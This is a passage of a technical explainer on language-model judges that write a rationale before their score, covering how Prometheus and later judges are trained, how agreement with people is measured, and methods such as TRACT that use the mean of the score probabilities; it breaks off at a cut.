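# Judge models that write a rationale before the score

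## What is a judge model that explains before it scores?

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares pieces of text, usually answers that other language models wrote. Researchers also call it an evaluator or a critic, and they call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Some judges return only a score, while others first write a rationale, which is an explanation of their assessment. A developer can get a rationale and then a score by asking a general-purpose model for both in that order, or by training a model on many examples of rationales followed by scores.

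Automated judging grew out of a shortage of graders for chat assistants, which answer open-ended requests, such as one for a travel post about Hawaii. No simple program can check whether such an answer is good. Older automatic measures count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, which works poorly when many different answers would do. People can grade the answers, but this is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace human graders. Its preferences matched those of people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

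Agreement was lower in a smaller test in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). Three annotators, at $30 each, labelled 80 pairs of answers as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 did the same job for $2 and matched the annotators' majority label on 52.7% of the pairs, compared with 71.7% for the average annotator. The annotators' figure is somewhat inflated because each one's own vote counted towards the majority. Using models as judges spread anyway because it was so much cheaper, and *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) described it as the standard way to evaluate language models.

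### Scoring one response, comparing two

In direct assessment, or pointwise scoring, the judge receives one response and returns a score on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses to the same instruction and returns a verdict on which is better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes the pairwise task as a function that takes an instruction and two responses, (i, r_m, r_n), and returns m or n.

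Both formats have drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, so 100 responses need 100 separate scores but 4,950 comparisons. Comparisons are also sensitive to the order of the two responses. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of an open model, Vicuna-13B, then swapped the order, the result changed on 66 of 80 questions. Zheng and colleagues warned that separate scores may miss small differences between responses and may shift more when the judge model is replaced. Developers mostly use comparisons to collect preferences for training other models, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), and separate scores where the absolute level matters, as in grading students' work against a rubric.

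A rubric is a written criterion with a description of what earns each score. One of the rubrics that Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, offer as an example asks whether a response is "formal enough to send to my boss". Prometheus is an early and well-known judge that writes its rationale first. Suppose that an employee called Sam asks an assistant to draft an email to a manager, and that a judge of this kind grades the draft:

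| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction (input) | Write an email asking my boss to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday. |
| Response to grade (input) | Hi Ms Okafor, I have a dentist appointment on Thursday, so could we move the budget meeting to Friday at 10? I'll send you the figures before then, no worries. Thanks a bunch, Sam |
| Rubric (input) | Is the email formal enough to send to my boss? 1: rude or full of slang. 2: casual for the most part. 3: polite, with some casual wording. 4: formal apart from one slip. 5: formal throughout. |
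| Reference answer (input) | Dear Ms Okafor, I have a medical appointment on Thursday. Would it be possible to move the budget meeting to Friday at 10 a.m.? I will send you the figures beforehand. Kind regards, Sam |
| Rationale and score (output) | The email makes a clear, polite request and gives a reason for it. "No worries" and "Thanks a bunch" are too casual for a message to a manager. [RESULT] 3 |

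The reference answer is an example answer that would earn the top score, and the judge receives it for comparison. [RESULT] marks the end of the rationale so that a program can find the score. Rationale-first prompts are still used with general-purpose models too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a prompt template for step-by-step reasoning followed by an integer score from 1 to 10.

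### Judges that return only a number

The main alternative to a judge that writes text is a scalar reward model. As Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, describes it, this is a language model with an added output layer, the value head, which turns the model's internal state into a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The training objective, the Bradley-Terry loss, treats the difference between two numbers as a prediction about that preference:

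p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the model gives draft A a reward of 1.2 and draft B a reward of 0.2, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability when people did prefer A. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both would not change it. Unlike a 3 on a rubric, a reward of 1.2 has no fixed meaning. To get a verdict from such a model, one scores each response separately and picks the one with the higher reward, as *JudgeBench* (2024) does when it tests reward models.

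A scalar model's output also doesn't show what is wrong with a bad response. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from school arithmetic. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10 and two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off the two for bundling. The solution being checked overlooked the word "each" and priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A number-only verifier, a classifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions, gave the solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A verifier trained to write out its check before answering found the faulty step and answered "No". Its average score over repeated checks was 0.0015. The example was chosen to show the difference, so it shows what a written check can catch but not how often it does.

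### Why the order matters

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, given an input x, is therefore a product:

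p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

If the output consists of a rationale and then a score, the product splits in two:

p(rationale, score | input) = p(rationale | input) × p(score | input, rationale)

The last factor is conditioned on the rationale. The model computes the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 from text that includes the finished rationale, so a different rationale can lead to a different score.

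For example, suppose that when the judge scores Sam's email, it writes a rationale about the casual phrases 60% of the time, and that a score of 3 then has a probability of 0.7. The other 40% of the time, it writes about the clear and polite request, and a 3 then has a probability of 0.3. Over many runs, the judge will give a 3 about 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54). In any single run, the probability of a 3 is either 0.7 or 0.3, depending on which rationale the judge wrote.

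A score-first judge works through the other split:

p(score, rationale | input) = p(score | input) × p(rationale | input, score)

When a judge model gives its score first, the score cannot depend on the rationale. These models usually use causal attention, in which the computation at each position can draw only on earlier positions. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, point out that one could stop a score-first judge right after the score without changing it. The rationale does depend on the score, so it can be a justification of a number the model has already written. Wang and colleagues used this argument in 2023 against a popular judging prompt that asked for two scores on the first line and the explanation below.

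The argument covers only the text of the rationale. The request for a rationale is part of the input, so it can affect the score whether the rationale comes before or after it. Chiang and Lee found that ChatGPT's ratings tracked human ratings better when the prompt asked for an explanation after the rating than when it asked for a number alone. They suspect that the request steers the model towards ratings that are easier to explain, but they did not test this. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations in different languages, reports a similar pattern outside judging. Models picked largely the same passages as evidence whether they listed the passages before or after their explanation.

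The factorisation also does not guarantee that the rationale's influence improves the score. A mistaken rationale can pull the score away from the right value. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) describes a trained essay grader that writes the score first, and reports that the rationale-first version was less accurate. p(score | input, rationale) may also barely change from one rationale to another, in which case the rationale would have little effect on the score. Only experiments can show whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the score.

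### Where the training method came from

Researchers trained models on written reasoning followed by an answer before they used the method for judges. In 2022, researchers showed that very large models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Small models gained little from it. Some groups had already trained models on reasoning steps that people wrote, but these steps were expensive to collect.

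Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, had a large model write the steps instead. Their chain-of-thought fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model) has three stages. First, the teacher, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, reasons through each question and gives an answer. Next, a filter discards every sample with a wrong answer. Finally, a much smaller student model trains on the remaining questions, each followed by the teacher's rationale and answer.

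A student model with 6.7 billion parameters reached 33% accuracy on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems after training on rationales. It reached 15% after training on answers alone and 5% when the researchers only prompted it to reason. On a test of common-sense questions, training on rationales did worse, with 57% accuracy against 76% for training on answers alone. Ho and colleagues also noted that the filter checks only answers, so a faulty rationale that happens to end in the right answer stays in the training data. This happens most easily with multiple-choice questions.

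Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, scaled the approach up to 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 tasks. Training on them raised the accuracy of two models from Google's Flan-T5 family by 4.3 and 2.6 percentage points on a set of 27 hard tasks not covered in training. OpenAI's Codex wrote each rationale after receiving the correct answer, because the researchers found that this order gave much better text. The Flan-T5 models, in contrast, learned to write the reasoning before the answer. Later that year, some of the same researchers trained Prometheus in a similar way, replacing the question with a text to grade and the answer with a score.

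### Measuring agreement

To check a judge, researchers compare its output with reference judgments, which come from people or, in many studies, from GPT-4. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the two usual tests: whether the judge's scores correlate with the reference scores, and whether the judge gives the higher score to the response that the reference prefers. Take five drafts of Sam's email, with draft C the one shown above:

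| Draft | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Both rows average 3. Multiplying the person's difference from 3 by the judge's difference from 3 for each draft, then adding the five products, gives 5. Dividing that by the square root of 10 × 6, the two sums of squared differences, gives r ≈ 0.65. A constant difference in severity does not affect r. A judge that gave drafts B to E the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have r = 1 on those four even though it disagreed with the person on every one.

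Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order. The five drafts form ten pairs. The judge orders seven correctly, reverses D and E, and gives equal scores to A and B and to C and E. Its accuracy is 70% if ties count as errors and 80% if each earns half a point. A whole-number scale from 1 to 5 produces many ties, and researchers handle them differently. For Prometheus, Kim and colleagues mostly had the judge score both responses again until one scored higher.

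A judge can do well on correlation and badly on accuracy, or the reverse, so neither figure can substitute for the other. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all answers, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.47. Much of that came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor, and among answers to the same prompt the correlation fell to 0.27. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's individual scores tied 59.8% of the time. Direct comparison of the same pairs produced ties 3.9% of the time and agreed with the reference far more often.

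### What proponents claim for rationales

Proponents make three claims for judges that write a rationale first. The first is that their scores are more reliable. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) says that explanations make results more accurate and closer to human judgment, which the two measures above can test.

Another claim is that explaining before scoring makes degenerate output less common. Such output repeats itself, does not end, has no content, or lacks a score that a program can read. The original claim is narrower. Kim and colleagues credit the phrase [RESULT] between the rationale and the score with preventing degeneration in Prometheus, so their claim is more about the delimiter than the reasoning.

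The third claim is interpretability, meaning that people can see why a response received its score. Zheng and colleagues listed it in 2023 as one of the two main benefits of using language models as judges, along with scalability. If this holds for Sam's email, the two casual phrases cited in the rationale caused the 3, and replacing them would raise the score.

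## How is such a judge trained?

Prometheus is the best-documented example, because Kim and colleagues published its data, prompts and settings in 2023. They wanted an alternative to GPT-4, which was expensive for large jobs and which OpenAI could change without notice. Prometheus is now outdated because it builds on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that newer models have overtaken. But developers of judges in 2025 and 2026 have kept much of its training method while changing where the rationales come from.

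### Writing 100,000 examples

Each training example has the same six parts as the grading of Sam's email above, four in the input and two in the output. Kim and colleagues call the rationale feedback. No existing dataset had all of these parts, so the researchers used GPT-4 to build one, the Feedback Collection, in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, chosen at random, and asked it for a new one. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics, so that the judge would see similar criteria in different words. Ten rounds of this brought the total to 1,000 rubrics.
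3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to fit each rubric, which made 20,000, and a reference answer for each. A rubric about formality needs instructions such as a request for an email, since it would make no sense for a maths problem.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and a rationale for each response. This gave 100,000 examples.

The dataset has exactly 20,000 examples of each score, because a judge trained mostly on 5s could learn to guess 5 whatever the response. The researchers also controlled response length, because language models used as judges tend to favour longer responses. The prompt stated how many sentences the reference answer had and asked for a response of the same length. Most responses were about 200 tokens long at every score level, so length gave little clue to the score.

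### The score came first

In the fourth step, the prompt gave GPT-4 a target score. For an example like Sam's email, GPT-4 would receive the instruction, the rubric and the reference answer, along with a request to write a response that would get a 3 and feedback explaining that score. The 3 in the dataset is therefore the target score, and no one graded the finished email to check it. GPT-4 did not always hit its target. When the researchers had the same version of GPT-4 grade test responses made this way, without showing it the targets, its scores correlated with the targets at about 0.74.

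The rationales in the training data therefore explain a score that already existed. GPT-4 wrote them from p(rationale | input, score), but Prometheus has to learn p(rationale | input), because it has no score when it starts to write. It must choose whether to begin with praise or criticism based on the email alone. An opening such as "The email makes a clear, polite request" already makes some scores more likely than others, so much of the judgment may take place in the first few words, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

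Kim and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to end its feedback with a sentence containing the phrase "So the overall score is" followed by the number. Prometheus learned to do the same. In some of the outputs printed in their paper, the rationale ends with that sentence, so the number after the [RESULT] delimiter only repeats the score.

Some later researchers avoid giving the teacher, the model that writes the training rationales, information that the trained judge will not have. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that a model can learn to reproduce a text only from information in its own input. The paper builds its training data from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The teacher assesses each response without seeing the other response or the mark, and a filter then selects which examples to keep. The paper calls this label-blind distillation,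 where distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs.

### The training itself

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-Chat, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors. They trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct next token. They computed the loss only on the output, and found that including the input as well produced a worse judge.

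The loss for one example is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the product of token probabilities given earlier, so it is a sum with one term for each output token. For Sam's email, x is the instruction, the draft, the rubric and the reference answer, and the terms cover the rationale, the delimiter and the score:

L = −log p("The" | x) − log p("email" | x, "The") − … − log p("3" | x, rationale, [RESULT])

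Suppose the rationale and delimiter have 40 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5 and the score, 3, a probability of 0.4. With natural logarithms, the 40 tokens contribute about 27.7 to the loss and the score contributes about 0.9, or 3% of the total, so training mostly teaches the model to write like GPT-4. The model also learns to predict the score from GPT-4's rationale, but the finished judge has to predict it from a rationale it wrote itself.

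### How well Prometheus matched people and GPT-4

The best-known result comes from a test in which annotators graded just 45 responses, each with its own rubric. Scores from the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus correlated with theirs at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model. The 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the test is too small to establish whether Prometheus or GPT-4 is better. The researchers also left out all maths and coding questions, where they expected GPT-4 to be hard to beat.

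The correlation with human scores was much lower in a larger test. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared the same judge with people on 2,000 responses from FLASK, a benchmark with 12 general rubrics for qualities such as readability and factual accuracy. The judge's correlation was 0.449, compared with 0.679 for a newer version of GPT-4.

Most of the original tests used GPT-4 as the standard instead of people. The table shows the correlations for the 13-billion-parameter model before and after training:

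| Test set | Llama-2-Chat | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.860 | 0.743 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.466 | 0.925 |
| MT Bench | −0.020 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.467 | 0.835 |

GPT-4 wrote Feedback Bench in the same way as the training data, and the reference score for each response is the one it was written to earn. Prometheus was trained on 100,000 responses that GPT-4 wrote to earn particular scores, which helps explain why it matched the reference scores better than GPT-4 did. The other three benchmarks contain answers from ordinary chat models, and the reference scores are the ones GPT-4 gave them. For these three, the last column shows how closely GPT-4's scores matched its earlier ones when it graded the same answers again.

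Prometheus improved on Llama-2-Chat in every test, but its correlation was only about 0.47 on data unlike its training data. Kim and colleagues suspect that the instructions were too different, since those in the training data are long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for ideas about traffic and air pollution, while the benchmarks contain many short questions. On FLASK, a Llama model they trained on other examples from that benchmark did better than Prometheus, with a correlation of 0.517.

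Prometheus was trained only to score single responses, but it also got better at picking the response that people prefer. On 221 pairs from a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it gave the preferred response the higher score 79.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for Llama-2-Chat and 88.7% for GPT-4.

### What the rubric and the reference answer contribute

To see which parts of the input mattered, the researchers trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge with one part missing and measured the correlation with GPT-4's scores again:

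| Training data | Feedback Bench, known rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Leaving out the rationales lowered all three figures too.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the reference answer matters most, because without one a judge has to work out what a good answer would look like before it can grade the response. This is plausible, but the large drop on Feedback Bench may partly reflect how the data was made. GPT-4 wrote both the reference answers and the responses, so similarity to the reference answer could predict the score unusually well. On Vicuna Bench, where other models wrote the responses, removing the rubric hurt performance about as much as removing the reference answer.

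Omitting the rubric hardly lowered performance when the judge had seen the same rubrics in training. GPT-4 had written each instruction for a particular rubric, so the judge could perhaps guess the criterion from the instruction. Performance dropped much more with new rubrics, which the judge faces when users write their own.

Training with reference answers also seems to make a judge depend on them. In the 2024 study, Kim and colleagues removed the reference answers from FLASK and remeasured how well the judges' scores correlated with people's. For the smaller Prometheus 2 judge, the correlation fell from 0.545 to 0.425. For its base model, which had no training as a judge, it fell only from 0.374 to 0.331, and for GPT-4 from 0.679 to 0.616. Without reference answers, the trained judge was still better than its base model, but it had lost much of its advantage. This is a practical problem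 because someone has to supply a reference answer for every new instruction. For Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, the Prometheus researchers got theirs from GPT-4, the model they were trying to replace.

### Prometheus 2: merging two judges

The first Prometheus could compare two responses only by scoring each one separately. Prometheus 2 can either score a single response or compare two directly. To train it, Kim and colleagues built a second dataset, the Preference Collection, from the Feedback Collection. The five responses to each instruction form ten pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 comparisons. In each pair, the response with the higher target score counted as the better one.

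GPT-4 then wrote a new rationale for each pair, again with the verdict provided beforehand. The prompt required it to reason through the similarities and differences between the two responses first and to name the better one only at the end, so the rationale reads as if the reasoning led to the verdict.

The researchers did not train a single model on both datasets. They trained one copy of a base model to score and another copy to compare, then merged the two. In the simplest version of merging, every parameter of the final model is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters in the two copies:

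θ_final = α × θ_score + (1 − α) × θ_compare

With α = 0.5, a parameter that is 0.2 in one copy and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. The final judges used a variant called DARE, which first discards a random part of the changes that training made to each copy and scales up the rest. The larger judge, built on the open model Mixtral-8x7B, gave these average results:

| Training | Scoring: correlation with GPT-4 | Comparing: agreement with people |
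|---|---|---|
| Scoring examples only | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparison examples only | not tested | 75.4% |
| Both, in one model | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Both, in two merged models | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training one model on both tasks made it slightly worse at scoring than training on scoring alone, while merging improved both abilities. To check whether merging any two judges would help, the researchers merged two smaller scoring judges that differed only in their random seed. The merged judge was slightly worse than a single one, so the gain seems to come from combining the two tasks, though the researchers could not fully explain why.

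Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores on FLASK, up from 0.449 for the first Prometheus. Some of this improvement came from the better base model. Even with no training as a judge, Mixtral matched GPT-4's scores better than the first Prometheus did (0.566 against 0.492 on Vicuna Bench, and 0.551 against 0.404 on MT Bench). But the researchers had to rerun untrained models until they produced a readable score, which would be impractical in everyday use.

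### Who writes the rationales now?

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a set of judges for many languages, is the closest successor to the original training method. It reused the 1,000 rubrics, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new examples because its text in languages other than English was more fluent. Claude wrote five responses per instruction, one for each score, with feedback, as GPT-4 had. Only half of the examples include a reference answer, so that the judge also learns to work without one.

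On translations of passages from books, training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.31 to 0.48. But on RewardBench, a general English test of choosing the better response, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.7%. The larger Prometheus 2 judge scored 74.1% on RewardBench, well below the untrained base model. Rationale training can still add a skill that a base model lacks, but a judge trained in 2024 may be worse than a newer general-purpose model with no judge training.

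Other developers have a teacher model grade existing material instead of writing responses on request. For *MIRA* (2026), a project on choosing training data, a leading commercial model scored text samples on several criteria and gave a brief rationale for each score. Small models then learned to produce both. *VeriFine* (2026) uses a similar method for reasoning about driving and robot navigation, with Claude Opus 5 as the teacher. In these projects the teacher chooses the score itself, so its rationale doesn't have to justify a number from the prompt, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

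Where correct verdicts are available, developers can filter out some of those mistakes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a teacher writes explanations and verdicts, and the student trains on the ones that reach the correct verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used this method for the first stage of training in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). A large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, compared pairs of responses criterion by criterion, and the researchers kept only the comparisons whose final preference matched the dataset's label. They fine-tuned judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 of these, then continued with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on reasoning is also the main method in *R3* (2025) and its multilingual counterpart *mR3* (2025), two projects on judges that can follow any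 rubric.

A judge can also learn from its own rationales. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, argue that a teacher's text differs too much from what the student would write, and that this hurts training. Their judges, called FARE, learn from 2.5 million examples with known correct judgments but no rationales. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The current judge writes four assessments of each example in a new batch.
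2. A program discards those with a wrong judgment and keeps one of the correct ones at random. If all four are wrong, it drops the example.
3. The judge trains on what is left, and the updated judge starts the next round.

The researchers also remove the rationale from a fixed share of the examples and ask for the judgment alone, so that the judgment accounts for all of the loss instead of a few per cent of it. On JudgeBench, where random guessing scores 25%, the 20-billion-parameter FARE judge scored 64.3%, compared with 59.4% for gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model of the same size. GPT-5 scored 84.9% without any special training.

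These judges may need retraining as the models they grade improve. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On a set of difficult maths problems, the judges' accuracy fell for all three base models and all three training methods. Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped, and the retrained judges could still assess the older answers fairly well. The judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data.

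### Rationales inferred from human scores

People have graded a lot of text, but they rarely write down their reasons, because this takes much longer than giving a score. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the missing reasons in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. They gave a reasoning model each text and the human graders' instructions, but not the human score. The model graded each text 16 times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human score. They then trained a judge to write that reasoning followed by the score.

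The probabilities from the earlier example show what this filter does. There, the judge wrote about the casual phrases 60% of the time, and a 3 had a probability of 0.7 after such a rationale and 0.3 otherwise. If a person gave the email a 3, the share of matching attempts that criticise the casual phrases is:

0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.54 ≈ 78%

The filter raises the share of rationales about casual phrases from 60% to 78%. The other 22% praise the email but still give it a 3, and they stay in the data, as faulty rationales did with Ho and colleagues' filter. A matching score also doesn't prove that the person reasoned in the same way, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the 16 attempts matches, the text has no usable rationale, so the method helps least on texts where the model and people disagree most.

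The researchers tested the method on eight grading tasks covering short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how two sets of scores rank the same items. Training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's average from 0.197 to 0.281. Its agreement with people rose from 0.177 to 0.463 on the complexity of short stories, but fell from 0.275 to 0.048 on how engaging the stories were. The researchers suspect they had too little good data for the engagement task. Four large commercial models averaged 0.316 on the eight tasks with the original grading instructions and no further training.

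Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the human score and asked it to explain that score, much as GPT-4 had done for Prometheus. They then removed the number from the explanation and had a second model check whether the remaining text still led to the right score. They used these explanations, and the rationales written without the score, to write clearer grading instructions for the commercial models, but did not train judges on the explanations. On three of the tasks, instructions based on rationales written without the score gave a tau of 0.380 for stories, 0.370 for chatbot answers and 0.188 for summaries, compared with 0.330, 0.376 and 0.172 for instructions based on explanations of a known score.

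## Does training on rationales make the scores more accurate?

Trained judges usually do better than the models they started from, but this doesn't show that the rationales helped, because the training examples also teach the judge which scores to give. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, for example, Zhang and colleagues compared their judges with the original model, so the gain could have come from the human scores, the reconstructed reasoning or both. A better test would be to train two judges on the same examples, one with the rationales and one with the scores alone.

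Kim and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus. The table shows the correlation with GPT-4's scores:

| Training data | Feedback Bench, known rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales and scores | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Scores only | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |

On Feedback Bench, which closely resembles the training data, leaving out the rationales reduced accuracy almost as much as leaving out the reference answers. On Vicuna Bench, the rationales added only 0.044.

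On Vicuna Bench, the choice of base model mattered at least as much as the rationales. When the researchers kept the rationales but started from other 7-billion-parameter models, the correlation ranged from 0.404 (Llama 2 without chat training) to 0.470 (Code Llama, a version for programming). The benchmark also has only 320 responses, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.457 runs from about 0.37 to 0.54.

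### The same test with newer models

Chiang and colleagues made the same comparison in 2025 while developing TRACT, a training method for judges. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the data that Kim and colleagues had used, with the same cross-entropy loss:

| Test set | Mistral, scores only | Mistral, rationale first | Llama 3.1, scores only | Llama 3.1, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
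| Feedback Bench | 0.890 | 0.872 | 0.857 | 0.834 |
| FLASK | 0.355 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.484 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.429 | 0.463 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| MT Bench | 0.279 | 0.480 | 0.556 | 0.494 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.574 |

Training on rationales raised Mistral's average by 0.069, but nearly three quarters of that came from MT Bench, where rationales made the Llama judge worse. The results were more consistent on FLASK and Vicuna Bench. Both models gained between 0.03 and 0.06 on each, close to the 0.044 that Prometheus gained on Vicuna Bench. So training on rationales seems to help a little on responses unlike the training data. Most of the reference scores come from GPT-4, as in the Prometheus tests, so this is mainly a gain in agreement with GPT-4.

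The two papers report opposite effects on Feedback Bench. Training on rationales raised Prometheus's correlation by 0.174 on new rubrics but slightly lowered the correlations of both newer models. The difference comes from the score-only judges, whose correlations are 0.673 for Prometheus and 0.890 and 0.857 for the newer models. The three judges trained on rationales all fall between 0.83 and 0.88.

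One possible reason is the base model. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are stronger than Llama 2 and may be able to work out a score without writing anything down. Another is the amount of training. A score-only judge learns from just the score in each example, while a rationale supplies many more tokens, so the score-only judge may need more updates to its parameters. Kim and colleagues used 28 examples per update, or about 3,600 updates per pass through the data. Chiang and colleagues used 8 examples per update and made two passes, for about 25,000 updates in total. Both papers used the same sampling settings, so these are unlikely to be the cause.

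The base model and the number of updates changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Neither of the newer models showed the large gain seen in 2023.

### Cross-entropy loss ignores the distance between scores

TRACT addresses a problem with the cross-entropy loss, not with the rationales. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the right score is 1, and two judges each give it a probability of 0.6. One judge puts the remaining 0.4 on a score of 2, and the other puts it on a score of 5. Both have the same loss on the score, −log 0.6, or about 0.51. But a person who relies on the scores would much prefer the first judge, because it is never off by more than one point.

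The same problem affects how a judge turns its probabilities into a score. Suppose that the judge has finished its rationale for Sam's email and computes these probabilities for the next token:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The most likely score is 3. But the judge gives a combined probability of 0.50 to scores above 3 and only 0.15 to scores below it, and a plain 3 discards this information. The mean keeps it:

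0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

Which number is better depends on how one counts errors. If the probabilities are accurate, a 3 is exactly right 35% of the time, more often than any other prediction, while a 3.5 is never exactly right. For squared error, the expected cost of predicting a number v is

1.15 + (3.5 − v)²

where 1.15 is the variance of the five scores under these probabilities. The cost is lowest at v = 3.5. Predicting 3 costs 1.40. Drawing a score at random according to the probabilities, which is what a judge does at the usual sampling temperature of 1.0, costs 2.30 on average, because the randomness of the draw adds a second 1.15.

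The mean also separates responses that would otherwise tie. If the probabilities for another draft of the email were 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10, the most likely score would again be 3, but the mean would be 3.1, so the first draft would rank higher.

Michal Lukasik, one of TRACT's developers, had proposed this use of the mean with other colleagues in 2024, calling it RAIL, for regression-aware inference. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, not just its text.

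### Does the mean also suit correlation?

Researchers mostly judge the judges by correlation, not by squared error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, proved that the same prediction is best for both. Let μ be the true average score of a response, given everything the judge has in front of it, including its own rationale. Any prediction f that uses only this information has the same covariance with the actual score as with μ. Therefore

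correlation(f, score) = correlation(f, μ) × (standard deviation of μ ÷ standard deviation of the score)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on f. The correlation between f and μ is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when f is μ itself or a positive multiple of μ plus a constant, such as 2μ + 3. The theorem is about the true average, but a judge can only compute the mean of its own probabilities, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

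The gain from using the mean instead of the ordinary sampled score can be small. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on three judges, without retraining them. Averaged over the four test sets, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.591 to 0.607 for the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, from 0.512 to 0.521 for a briefly trained Mistral-7B, and from 0.436 to 0.437 for an untrained Qwen3-8B.

Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, fell for all three. For Prometheus 2 it went from 0.493 to 0.478, possibly because the usual version of tau adjusts for ties, which are common among whole-number scores but very rare among means. Someone who needs a ranking should therefore check the mean on their own data before switching to it.

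### How TRACT trains a judge

Taking the mean at the end doesn't change what the judge learned. Lukasik and colleagues' next step, called RAFT, was to train on the squared error of the mean:

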